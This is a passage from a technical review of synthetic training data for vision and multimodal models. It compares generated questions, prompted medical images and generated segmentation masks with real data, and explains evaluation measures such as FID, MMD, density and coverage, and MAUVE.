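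Each surviving pair becomes one answer, with the informative response as the reasoning and the precise response as the conclusion. The student then trains in a single stage. In each example, it writes the image's caption and then answers the synthetic question, if one survived the filter. Multimodal models more often train on captions first and questions afterwards, but Cheng and colleagues found that the second stage can erase what the model learned in the first. On writing recipes, LLaVA's score fell from 25.3 after the caption stage to 16.2 after the question stage, while single-stage training gave 24.8. However, Qwen2-VL, a smaller model with 2 billion parameters, did better in biomedicine with two stages.

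### Results against data written by GPT models

The comparison datasets used the same images and captions. For biomedicine, GPT-4 had written one set of questions from the captions alone, and GPT-4V had written another from a version of the data with rewritten captions. For food, fixed rules had turned recipes into questions, and for remote sensing, the team used GPT-4o to write them. The table gives each student's average score after single-stage training. The averages combine accuracy, recall and overlap with a reference text, so they are comparable only within a domain.

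| Domain | Training data written by | LLaVA-v1.6 (8B) | Qwen2-VL (2B) | Llama-3.2 (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | none (unadapted model) | 44.7 | 41.2 | 53.9 |
| Biomedicine, original captions | GPT-4 | 46.1 | 41.3 | 48.8 |
| Biomedicine, original captions | fine-tuned generator | 58.3 | 54.3 | 60.7 |
| Biomedicine, rewritten captions | GPT-4V | 55.5 | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Biomedicine, rewritten captions | fine-tuned generator | 60.3 | 55.7 | 62.0 |
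| Food | none (unadapted model) | 33.8 | 37.1 | 48.0 |
| Food | fixed rules | 34.1 | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| Food | fine-tuned generator | 42.0 | 40.3 | 47.8 |
| Remote sensing | none (unadapted model) | 53.8 | 47.9 | 52.9 |
| Remote sensing | GPT-4o | 61.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| Remote sensing | fine-tuned generator | 70.8 | 58.8 | 69.1 |

Models trained on the fine-tuned generator's data scored higher in every average than models trained on the rival data, but lower on some individual tasks. In remote sensing, all three models wrote better captions when trained on GPT-4o's data (LLaVA scored 74.2, against 72.1 with the generator's data), and Qwen2-VL also classified land use better (67.0 against 61.8). In biomedicine, GPT-4V's data gave better results on two tasks. On yes-no questions about radiology images, LLaVA scored 76.2 with GPT-4V's data, against 73.3 with the generator's. On yes-no questions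 about tissue samples, Qwen2-VL scored 61.4 against 53.6.

In some cases adaptation did not improve the student. Llama-3.2's average score on food was 48.0 before training and 47.8 after, mostly because its score for listing the foods in a picture fell from 47.6 to 42.0. On a set of multiple-choice medical questions, it scored 51.9 both before training and after training on the better captions.

Some of the test tasks used the same datasets as the training data. The seed data included VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, and some captions came from Recipe1M and NWPU, which supply the recipe-writing and captioning tests. Cheng and colleagues kept the test examples themselves out of training. VQA-RAD provides two of the seven biomedical scores. Without them, LLaVA's lead over GPT-4V's data falls from 4.8 points to 3.1, and its lead over GPT-4's data falls from 12.2 to 11.9.

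The generator's data was better for training than GPT-4's, even though it contained more mistakes. Raters scored the generator's biomedical answers 75.1 for accuracy and GPT-4's 84.4. For the rewritten captions, the generator scored 79.6 and GPT-4V 87.5. But the generator's questions scored 83.2 for complexity, compared with 41.7 for GPT-4's. GPT-4 asked, for example, what the red arrow in a scan points to, which the caption already says. A model can answer such questions correctly and learn little about scans.

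### Which parts of the method produced the gain?

Cheng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained LLaVA. Its biomedical average was 44.7 before adaptation and 58.3 with the full method. Training on captions alone lowered the average to 26.7. Training on the seed tasks alone, which contain no biomedical captions, raised it to 49.8, and adding biomedical captions to those tasks raised it to 55.3. The generated questions added only the last 3.0 points. In food, they added 3.4 points, from 38.6 to 42.0.

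A student trained on seed tasks and captions, without any generated questions, scored 9 points higher than one trained on GPT-4's data. This is probably because the seed tasks teach the student to reason and then give a short, definite answer, which most of the tests require. An organisation with many captioned images could try this cheaper combination before training a generator.

Without the filter, the student's biomedical average fell to 31.2 when it trained on precise responses and to 44.4 when it trained on informative ones. The food averages were 37.9 and 37.6 respectively, against 42.0 with the filter. Wrong answers may explain part of the biomedical drop, since 31.2 is well below the unadapted model's score. But removing the filter also changed the form of the answers, so the student saw either reasoning or a conclusion instead of one followed by the other. Errors cannot be the whole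 explanation, because precise responses were slightly more accurate than informative ones and still produced a much worse student. Separating the two effects would take a run with the filter and only one kind of response, which the ablations don't include.

### Writing questions with 240 domain examples

Li, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Questions Beyond Pixels*, trained a question-writing model on far fewer examples from its own field. Automatically generated questions about aerial images tend to be generic, such as "Are there boats in the image?" To make them more specific, the model takes an image and a sentence of everyday knowledge, for instance that boats are found on water, and writes a question that draws on both. The sentence comes from ConceptNet, a public database of common facts, and includes the object that is the answer.

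The model has 224 million parameters, very few by current standards, and trains in three stages. It learns to caption remote-sensing images, then to write knowledge questions about ordinary photographs using 16,098 examples, and finally trains on 240 annotated images from the target dataset. Li and colleagues compared its output with questions written by people, using BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of generated words that also appear in the human version. The full model scored 41.9 and the best rival 34.1. Removing the caption stage lowered the score to 34.9, removing the photograph stage lowered it to 32.5, and removing the last stage lowered it to 16.0. On a second dataset, the full model beat the same rival by only 1.2 points. With just 60 annotated images, the scores fell only slightly.

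Ten English speakers also compared the model's questions with human ones for 60 images, and judged about a quarter of the model's questions to be as good or better. Some outputs did not fit the input. Given the sentence that a river is dangerous to cross, the model generated a question about what is dark green and rises during heavy rain. Li and colleagues measured only the quality of the questions and did not train a student model on them, so it is unknown whether questions of this quality would help one.

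### Captions for images that already have labels

When images are already labelled, a language model can add descriptions that carry more information than a class name. Enomoto and Yamaguchi (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to do this, without fine-tuning it, in *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions*. The prompt includes the class name and the field, with an instruction to write 50 words on what distinguishes the photograph from others in the field. Each image gets three captions, one each on general appearance, shape and texture.

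The student is again CLIP, which can train directly on captions. Enomoto and Yamaguchi added a term to its training loss that pulls images and captions of the same class together. Trained on all the labelled images, a CLIP student averaged 82.1% over twelve datasets, against 81.5% with the standard caption "a photo of a" plus the class name. With a stronger version of CLIP, the difference was under 0.2 points. The captions helped more when labels were scarce. With four images per class, the student averaged 56.0% over thirteen datasets, against 52.6% with the standard caption.

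The captions can also be used to classify images without any training. Enomoto and Yamaguchi averaged CLIP's embeddings of all the captions for a class and assigned each test image to the class with the closest average. With eight images per class, this reached 60.8% accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 57.5% for their fine-tuned student. Fine-tuning was unstable with so few images and did better only at 32 per class. A factory with very few examples of a rare defect could try the averaging method first, with almost no extra work.

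The choice of captioning model made little difference to accuracy. In a test on three datasets with eight images per class, student models trained on captions from five Google and OpenAI models reached between 71.1% and 72.2% accuracy, with the cheapest captioning model giving the lowest result. However, the prompt reveals the class, so a model could describe a typical crack instead of the one in the photograph, and this would not necessarily show up in the accuracy figures.

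*WaferSAGE* (Xu and Lian, 2026) also fine-tunes only the student, in a field closer to the tile factory. Its images are wafer maps, which show where the defects lie on a disc of silicon chips. Gemini 3 Flash describes each map, and another language model turns the description into a checklist of terms that a good answer must include or avoid. The description and checklist are then used to write eight to ten questions with answers for each map. Fine-tuning a Qwen3-VL student with 4 billion parameters on these questions, using LoRA, raised its score from about 4.0 to 6.48 out of 10, as judged by GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Flash scored 7.15. However, Gemini 3 Flash also drafted the test checklists, which people then verified, so the test may favour answers that resemble Gemini's.

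### Rewarding the generator for useful examples

Cheng and colleagues' generator learns to imitate its seed tasks, whether or not such tasks are what a student most needs. Several methods from 2026 use reinforcement learning instead, which scores each output and adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more probable. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) states the aim for text as

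$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D))\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the generator, $D$ a dataset it writes, $\mathcal{A}$ the procedure that trains a student on $D$, and $\Phi$ a measure of how good the student is. Computed directly, each reward would require a whole dataset and a whole training run, which could cost thousands of times as much as ordinary reinforcement learning. The method instead estimates how much each example influences $\Phi$ through the training process and uses that as the example's reward.

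*Ask to Distill* (2026) keeps both the student and a stronger teacher model fixed during the search. Its question writer starts as a copy of the student. For each candidate question, the student writes an answer, the program runs the teacher on that answer, and the reward depends on how much useful supervision the teacher provides. This stage doesn't need correct answers.

The reward can also depend on realism. *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns texts annotated to mark the parts of an argument. It rewards the generator when a second model, trained to tell real examples from synthetic ones, classifies the generator's output as real. In early experiments the generator sometimes made only shallow changes to the real example it started from, so the reward also includes a penalty for similarity to that example.

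For images, recent methods often have a model write its own training questions. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (Liang, Zhou et al., 2026) starts with an open model, such as Qwen3-VL, and a collection of unlabelled pictures. In each round, the current model proposes questions with answers. The original, unadapted model then rewrites them to be harder and discards any that cannot be answered from the picture or that have not become harder. The current model trains on the rest, about 10,000 examples. Using the original model for editing is meant to stop the questions from becoming repetitive.

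After two rounds, the average question score was about 82% higher than the original model's. GPT-5.4 judged how much visual searching and reasoning each question required, and a separate program measured how much the questions about each image differed. These scores don't measure whether the answers are right. The models' own accuracy on question-answering tests stayed about the same, which suggests that wrong answers did little harm. The pictures were everyday scenes, for which a general model's answers are more reliable than they would be for X-rays or glaze.

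*RISE* (2026) uses about 47,000 unlabelled images to train one copy of a model to write questions and another to answer them. The answering model tries each question ten times, and *RISE* builds the label from those attempts. It keeps only questions whose answer consistency is between 0.3 and 0.8, which removes questions that are too easy to teach the model anything and questions whose labels are little better than guesses.

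*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reduces the role of free text. A trained model converts each image into a structured description, such as a list of the objects in a photograph with their positions, or the values in a chart. A fixed library of program templates then builds questions from that description. For the factory, the description could list each defect on a tile with its type and location, and a template could ask how many cracks there are. The program would count the listed cracks correctly, but the answer would still be wrong if the model had missed a hairline crack.

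## Is fine-tuning needed, or is prompting a general model enough?

Fine-tuning an image generator takes real examples, a powerful GPU and someone who knows how to do it, while a commercial image model needs only a prompt. Fine-tuning doesn't always take much compute, though. Dushenev and colleagues trained their crack adapter in 200 steps on a single GPU. Fine-tuning also teaches the generator what the field's images look like, including their conventions. A chest X-ray has a standard frame, and a factory camera photographs every tile from the same height under the same lamp. A general model asked for a cracked tile has no information about these conventions, and may well draw a bathroom floor instead of a tile photographed in a factory.

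Prompting a general model may be enough, since the largest ones have trained on so many pictures that they may already have learned most of what fine-tuning would add. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) offers some support for this. Its researchers lightly fine-tuned Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator, to return its analysis of a picture as another picture. The adapted model matched or beat the best results on several tests of image understanding, and they conclude that the original model already had this understanding. This doesn't show that the model can draw a rare defect correctly. For writing questions, Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned generator produced better training data than GPT-4V. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that recent image models often produced worse training data than older ones.

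### Medical images from a prompt

Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, tested prompting on medical images with Nano Banana, Google's general image generator. They asked for ten chest X-rays at a time, varying sex, age, weight, posture and lung texture, and collected 150 of healthy people and 150 of pneumonia patients. They used 220 of these images to train a classifier pretrained on ImageNet and kept the rest for validation and testing. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on the same number of real X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. They tested both versions on real X-rays from other sources.

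They did the same for kidney stones in CT scans. For detached retinas in photographs of the back of the eye, they compared their student with VisionFM, a large model pretrained on eye images and fine-tuned on real photographs.

The table gives AUROCs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

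| Task and test set | Test images | Trained on generated images | Trained on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, RSNA | 14,863 | 0.877 (0.843–0.910) | 0.908 (0.891–0.925) |
| Pneumonia, Chest X-Ray set (includes children) | 5,856 | 0.792 (0.747–0.837) | 0.845 (0.812–0.877) |
| Kidney stones | 4,122 | 0.711 (0.600–0.823) | 0.749 (0.602–0.897) |
| Detached retina, public set | 1,149 | 0.963 (0.948–0.975) | 0.937 (0.905–0.969) |
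| Detached retina, private set | 141 | 0.663 (0.627–0.698) | 0.628 (0.558–0.700) |

These scores depend on cleaning the images first. Nano Banana's X-rays carried a digital watermark and showed more of the body than a chest X-ray should, so Peng and colleagues cropped off the bottom 30%. When they trained on the uncropped images, the AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.643 on the Chest X-Ray set, but only from 0.877 to 0.865 on RSNA. They do not explain the difference. For retinal images, cropping made no significant difference, perhaps because the watermark lay outside the eye. The watermark appeared on images of both healthy and ill patients, so a model could not use it to tell them apart.

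The stones, which determine the label, were the least convincing part of the generated CT images. An expert rated the scans without stones 4.92 out of 5 for plausibility and those with stones 3.40, remarking that some stones were too round. Peng and colleagues turned the expert's comments into editing instructions for the ten worst images, and the average rating of those images rose from 3.10 to 4.30.

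### Why "not significantly different" is weaker than "equal"

Peng and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the first four rows of the table. For kidney stones, the student trained on generated scans scored 0.038 lower than the one trained on real scans. If the two intervals are independent, their half-widths combine to

$$\sqrt{0.112^2 + 0.148^2} \approx 0.185,$$

so the true difference could lie anywhere from 0.22 lower to 0.15 higher. The range includes zero, which is all that "not significant" means. It also includes a student that does hardly better than guessing.

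To show that generated images are as good as real ones, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, say 0.05, and then check that the whole range for the difference stays within that limit. The RSNA result would fail, because the same calculation gives a range from 0.069 lower to 0.007 higher. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their experiments for such a test. Real images did better in all three comparisons that used equal numbers of real and generated images.

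The intervals probably also understate the uncertainty. Each run drew a new sample of real images but reused the same generated ones, so the intervals leave out how much results might vary with a second batch from Nano Banana. The private retinal set contains only 30 detached retinas, and for so few patients a standard formula gives an uncertainty of about ±0.12 around an AUROC of 0.66. That is more than three times the published range, which seems to reflect differences between training runs rather than between patients.

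A student can also rank patients correctly and still give wrong probabilities. Calibration measures how well predicted risk matches actual risk, so about 30% of patients given a 30% risk should be ill. The students trained on generated images were better calibrated than the comparison models for kidney stones and on the Chest X-Ray set, but generally worse on RSNA. On the retinal sets, VisionFM was better calibrated over part of the range. Where the students were worse, they tended to overestimate the risk. Part of the error on the public retinal set may come from the class balance, since half the generated retinas were detached but only 11% of the real ones were. Class balance cannot explain the gap on RSNA, where both training sets were half ill and half healthy.

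### A generator specialised for chest X-rays

Peng and colleagues also trained their pneumonia classifier on 300 images from RoentGen-v2, a diffusion model fine-tuned to produce chest X-rays. This classifier did about as well as the Nano Banana student on the Chest X-Ray set and better on RSNA. This is close to a direct test of the two approaches, but it used only 300 images from each generator, and the main attraction of a specialised generator is that it can produce many more.

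*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) describes RoentGen-v2, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on 68,000 X-rays with their reports. Each caption gave the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary, so a prompt could later set all of these. The fine-tuning took about 14 GPU-hours. The researchers then generated 565,154 images, discarding any whose apparent age, sex or race did not match the prompt after repeated attempts.

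A student model trained only on these synthetic images scored 0.756 on X-rays from the same source as the generator's training data, while one trained on 66,000 real images scored 0.772. On data from other hospitals, the student trained on synthetic images scored higher in two cases (0.715 against 0.700, and 0.753 against 0.721) and about the same in a third. Training on the synthetic images first and then the real ones gave the best results, raising the score on the original source to 0.798.

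RoentGen-v2 needed over a thousand times as many real images as the tile factory's 50 photographs of cracks. A hospital with few X-rays can still use the model, because Moroianu and colleagues released it publicly. The factory has no such generator for its tiles, so it must choose between prompting a general model and fine-tuning one on its 50 photographs.

### Drawing an image and its mask in one prompt

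A general model can also supply detailed labels. In *Leveraging Image Generators to Address Data Scarcity*, the forest-mapping study, researchers asked Nano Banana Pro for a split-screen picture. They wanted a drone photograph of regrowing forest in Quebec, seen from directly above, on the left, and the same scene with each plant species in its own flat colour on the right. A program then converted the colours into a mask. The prompts drew at random from lists of seasons, weather, lighting and ground textures to vary the results.

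More than 85% of the pictures were usable, and the Gen4Regen dataset contains 2,101 pairs. A person without forestry training could check a pair in 3 to 30 seconds, whereas labelling a real photograph by hand took about 20 minutes. The prompts had to be simple, because most pictures with more than five kinds of plant contained mistakes.

The researchers could also train on 199 photographs labelled by hand and the 25,106 labelled by a classifier (pseudo-labels). The table shows the results for their best student model, built on the vision model DINOv3. The F1 score weights all 23 classes equally. Every test used real photographs taken at least 20 kilometres from the training sites.

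| Added training data | Without hand-labelled images | With 199 hand-labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.6 |
| Generated pairs | 53.3 | 57.4 |
| Pseudo-labelled photographs | 48.9 | 55.6 |
| Both | 57.3 | 60.8 |

The study's headline gain of over 15 points comes from the last row, which combines the generated pairs with pseudo-labels, so the pairs account for only part of it. Alone, the pairs added 11.8 points to the hand-labelled images, and the pseudo-labels added 10.0. Together they added 15.2, less than the sum, because the student learned some of the same things from both. For a team that already has pseudo-labels, the generated pairs add 5.2 points. Another student, Mask2Former, gained 5.6 points from the pairs alone and 6.8 on top of pseudo-labels, so the overlap depends on the student.

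Training on the generated pairs alone also worked better than training on the hand-labelled images alone, though there were ten times as many generated pairs. Using Nano Banana Pro to label real photographs directly worked less well. It scored 36.7 on a subset of 60 photographs, compared with 50.2 for the classifier that produced the pseudo-labels.

Results like these may be hard to repeat with a different model. The researchers gave the same prompt to three other commercial generators and found the output unsatisfactory. Nano Banana 2 made coarser masks with obvious errors, GPT Image 2 produced scenes that looked much alike, and Grok Imagine used colours that did not match the plants. The share of usable output also fell from about 85% to under 25% after Google replaced the preview version of Nano Banana Pro with a newer one.

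### Fixing the answer before drawing the picture

*VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses general models to make picture questions for training multimodal language models. GPT-5.2 receives the name of a skill, such as judging depth, along with randomly chosen objects and settings. It writes a question, the answer, and an image prompt describing a scene in which that answer is correct. If the question is whether a dumpster or a candle is closer to the camera and the answer is the dumpster, the prompt must put the dumpster in front. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image then draws the scene. Because this method chooses $y$ first and then generates $x$, the label is wrong only when the image doesn't match the prompt.

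The pictures are often wrong, so another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each one with a one-sentence statement of the answer. The generator may edit a picture that fails, and the program discards it if it keeps failing. Zhou and colleagues checked one run of 140 attempts by hand. Gemini 3 Pro had rejected 30 of the 31 wrong pictures and 10 correct ones, which left 100 pictures, 99 of them correct.

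They trained three multimodal language models on 10,000 such examples. The smallest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, improved from 66.0% to 76.5% on a test of depth and distance and from 65.0% to 66.9% on questions about real-world photographs, but fell from 48.0% to 47.1% on MMMU, a test of university-level subjects. The method also worked without commercial models for drawing and checking. Qwen2.5-VL-3B still gained 9.2 points on the depth test when an open model drew the pictures and Qwen2.5-VL-3B checked its own training data.

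The pictures showed everyday things, which are common in the training data of general models. The check also covers only what the statement mentions. A scan with an unnaturally round kidney stone would probably pass, because it contains a stone. For the factory, the checker would have to detect hairline cracks, and a model that can do that reliably could label the factory's real photographs instead.

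### Has the general model already seen the test images?

Companies rarely disclose what their generators trained on, and the training data may include the public images that researchers use for testing. If so, the generator might produce something close to a test image, and a student model trained on it would score higher on the test than on new patients. This is called test-set contamination.

Close copies of training data seem to be uncommon, but looser kinds of memorisation are not. *MMDT* (2025) compared generated images with the training images that had the same captions. It found no clear copying of pixels but strong memorisation of concepts, and six generators reproduced the Getty Images watermark. For text, *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) examined 50 questions that a language model had written in the style of DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, and found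 that nine paraphrased questions in the original. The paper describes contamination as unlikely to be a significant factor, though nine in 50 is 18%.

In Peng and colleagues' retinal tests, the student scored 0.963 on the public set and 0.663 on the private one. The drop might reflect contamination, since they warn that Nano Banana may have trained on public medical data. But VisionFM's score fell slightly further, from 0.937 to 0.628, which suggests that the private images were harder. VisionFM is not a perfect control, because it had also seen many eye images before the test.

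Performance can drop between a public benchmark and private data even when no pretrained generator is used. Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, trained detectors on defects made from random noise patterns. The results on public benchmarks did not carry over to photographs of small load carriers, the reusable boxes that hold parts in factories. A classifier trained only on the synthetic defects reached an AUROC of 0.65 on real ones. The researchers suggest that the synthetic defects differed too much from the real ones.

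Private test data give better evidence, because the general model is very unlikely to have seen them. Peng and colleagues had 8,915 ultrasound images of neck arteries from a restricted health study, and trained a student model to estimate each person's age group. Adding 120 generated images of people aged 40 to 44 raised the average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.747. That is a surprisingly large gain for 120 images among 7,132, and the confidence intervals overlap. Replacing 240 real images with generated ones gave 0.729, with no measurable harm.

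They also generated images for people with a given body mass index, and adding 100 of them slightly reduced the student's errors. But when an expert compared 50 pairs of generated images, they picked the heavier person correctly in 18 pairs, wrongly in 16, and could not tell in 16. The images may have helped for some reason other than body mass.

### When to prompt and when to fine-tune

Prompting makes most sense when there are few real examples and the subject is probably common in a general model's training data, as with chest X-rays and retinal images. An easy way to check is to generate a few dozen images and show them to someone who knows the field. The features that determine the label need the closest inspection, since they were the weak point of the kidney scans.

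Fine-tuning is the better choice when the appearance is specific to one site and at least 20 or so good examples are available. It also suits projects that need a very large number of images. The forest researchers estimated that labelling 550,000 images with a commercial generator would cost over $55,000, or about ten cents each, whereas Moroianu and colleagues generated slightly more images in 360 GPU-hours. A model that the factory runs itself also does not change without notice. Some commercial terms of service may restrict using a model's output to train other models.

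Running the generator in-house keeps private images away from outside companies, but the generator can still reveal them. In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 11 image generators on 237,388 chest X-rays and found a high risk of identifying real patients from the output, regardless of image quality. Even the best generators did poorly on rare conditions, so fine-tuning does not guarantee good images of the cases most needed.

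A general model can also take real photographs as references, which supplies some of the local appearance without training. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) used 195 photographs from a production line. For each real defect, the researchers asked Google's Gemini to move it and vary its pattern while keeping the fabric's texture. They inspected every result by eye and added 1,000 images to the training set. *Training-Free Synthetic Data Generation with Dual IP-Adapter Guidance* (2025) also guides a generator with real images, and labels each new picture with its reference's class.

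The tile factory could start this way, with its 50 photographs of cracks as references. It could set aside 20 of them for testing and train two detectors, one with images from the prompted model and the other with images from a LoRA adapter trained on the remaining 30. With only 20 real cracks in the test, though, the factory could see only a large difference between the detectors.

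## How can one test whether generated data match the original data?

The factory can also compare the generated photographs directly with real ones, because training a detector on each generator's output doesn't show what is wrong with the images.

The usual measures compare embeddings of the generated and original images, because comparing the images pixel by pixel doesn't work. Moving a crack ten pixels to the left changes most of the pixels along it, although an inspector would call it the same kind of crack. Painting out a hairline crack changes very few pixels but turns a cracked tile into an intact one. The embeddings come from a network trained for some other task. For images the most common choice is Inception-v3, which learned to classify ImageNet photographs and gives 2,048 numbers per image. Each image becomes a point, and the measures compare the two resulting clouds of points.

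If a difference between images does not change the embedding, it cannot affect the score. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested six networks on microscope images of tissue. They altered 1,000 images in 25 ways and scaled each network's response from 0, for the alteration that affected it least, to 1, for the one that affected it most. The response to a quarter turn was 0.01 in one network and 0.51 in another. The response to blurring was 0.42 in Inception-v3 but only 0.03 in Virchow2, a network trained on tissue slides. The factory could run a similar test by painting the cracks out of some real photographs. If this hardly changes the score, the factory needs a different network.

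### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance summarises each cloud by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely each feature varies and which features vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better. With Inception-v3 embeddings, its name is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. For a single feature with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula shrinks to

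$$\mathrm{FD} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2.$$

Suppose the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.7 scores $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and so does one with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1, though only the first has lost variety. If the feature follows a bell curve, about 4.6% of real examples lie more than 2 from zero, compared with 0.4% of the first generator's examples and 5.5% of the second's. A student model trained on the first generator's output would get about a tenth as many of these unusual cases as it would from the same amount of real data.

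Real generators can have both faults at once. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split the distance into contributions from separate directions in the embedding. They compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and got an FID of 14.6. About 24% of that came from one direction, along which the generated images had shifted towards simple scenes with a single object. Another 4% came from a direction related to lighting and to indoor or outdoor settings. Along that direction, the generated images had the same average as the real ones but only 0.56 times the variance.

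FID also doesn't measure the quality of individual pictures. In the same setting, using more sampling steps or stronger guidance raised the pictures' scores on ImageReward, an automatic rating of single images, but made the FID worse.

The formula uses only means and covariances, so it misses everything else about the shape of the cloud. If a real feature takes only the values −1 and 1, equally often, a generator that produces a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gets a perfect score of 0, even though most of its examples fall where there are no real ones. *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays* (2025) makes this objection for medical images, where differences in the tails can matter most.

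The distance also needs many images. With $N$ images on each side, the estimate is too high by roughly $c/N$, where $c$ depends on the network, so Bhat and colleagues used 25,000 per side. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate from 50 photographs. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data-quality measures for medical AI, recommends FID for comparing models or versions, not as an absolute measure of quality.

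### Measures that do not assume a bell curve

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares pairs of points. It uses a kernel $k(a,b)$, a function that is largest when two points coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two real examples and $y$ and $y'$ two generated ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, a real and a generated example are on average as similar as two examples from the same set, so MMD is zero. With the common kernel $e^{-(a-b)^2/2h^2}$, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical, so it would detect the generator that filled the gap between −1 and 1. MMD can also be estimated without FID's upward bias, which helps with small samples.

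However, the width $h$ determines which faults raise MMD most. For the two invented generators above, a width of 0.3 gives 0.020 for the one that lost variety and 0.009 for the shifted one. A width of 3 gives 0.0016 and 0.0074, so the ranking reverses. MMD is also a single number, so it cannot show whether the generated images are unrealistic or too similar to each other.

Density and coverage separate these two faults. Around each real example $x_i$, draw a ball $B_i$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. With $N$ real examples and $M$ generated ones,

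$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_j \in B_i], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{some } y_j \in B_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Density is about 1 for a perfect generator and low when the images fall far from any real one. Coverage is the share of real examples with at least one generated example close by. Suppose the factory generates 1,000 cracks that all look like one dramatic specimen and fall inside the balls of 6 of its 50 photographs. With $k = 5$, density is $6/5 = 1.2$, which looks excellent, and coverage is only 12%.

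Bhat and colleagues use an older pair of metrics, precision and recall. To compute recall, one draws the balls around the generated examples and counts the real examples inside them. A single generated image far from all the others gets a very large ball, which may contain many real images.

A real example counts as covered if just one generated image is near it, so a generator that makes corner cracks ten times too rarely can still cover them. Generating more images also raises coverage, regardless of their quality. Comparing two equally large samples of real data gives a coverage of only about $1 - 2^{-k}$, which is 97% for $k = 5$.

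### MAUVE

MAUVE is a measure for text. A language model turns each text into an embedding, and a clustering program sorts the real and generated embeddings together into groups. Let $P$ be the shares of the real texts that fall in each group, and $Q$ the shares of the generated texts. MAUVE compares both with mixtures of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, using the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_i P_i \log (P_i/R_i)$, which is zero when two lists agree. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the points

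$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\big)$$

trace a curve, and the score is the area under it. Identical shares score 1. The constant $c$ is usually 5, and in that case two collections with no group in common score $1/252$, or about 0.004.

Generative perplexity, a simpler score for text, measures how improbable the generated text is under a fixed language model. Lower is better, and the calculation uses no real data. Franca and Tong (2026) show in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that a generator that always returns the single most probable text gets the best possible score. They also built a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages, producing the same gibberish every time. Its perplexity was 19.6, slightly better than a trained model's 20.7, but its MAUVE score was 0.004, compared with 0.896 for the trained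 model.

### Comparing real data with real data

A MAUVE score of 0.65 is hard to interpret without knowing what real data would score. *GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with e-mail counselling in German. The team had 124 real conversations that it could not publish, so it made a public substitute in two parts, both written entirely by people. Two counsellors wrote the 50 conversations in GEMCo-A. The 36 in GEMCo-B are e-mail exchanges between counsellors and students playing clients. The table shows how close each set came to the real messages.

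| Compared with real counselling messages | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Real messages (one half against the other) | 0.940 |
| GEMCo-A | 0.654 |
| GEMCo-A and GEMCo-B together | 0.560 |
| GEMCo-B | 0.195 |
| Two English collections of support and counselling dialogues | 0.004–0.005 |

The practical maximum here is 0.94, not 1. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms. The English dialogues also come from mental-health support but score at the bottom of the scale, so the substitute is far closer to the real messages than they are. The substitute is still clearly distinguishable from the real messages. GEMCo-B's score of 0.195 shows that people can write text that scores badly.

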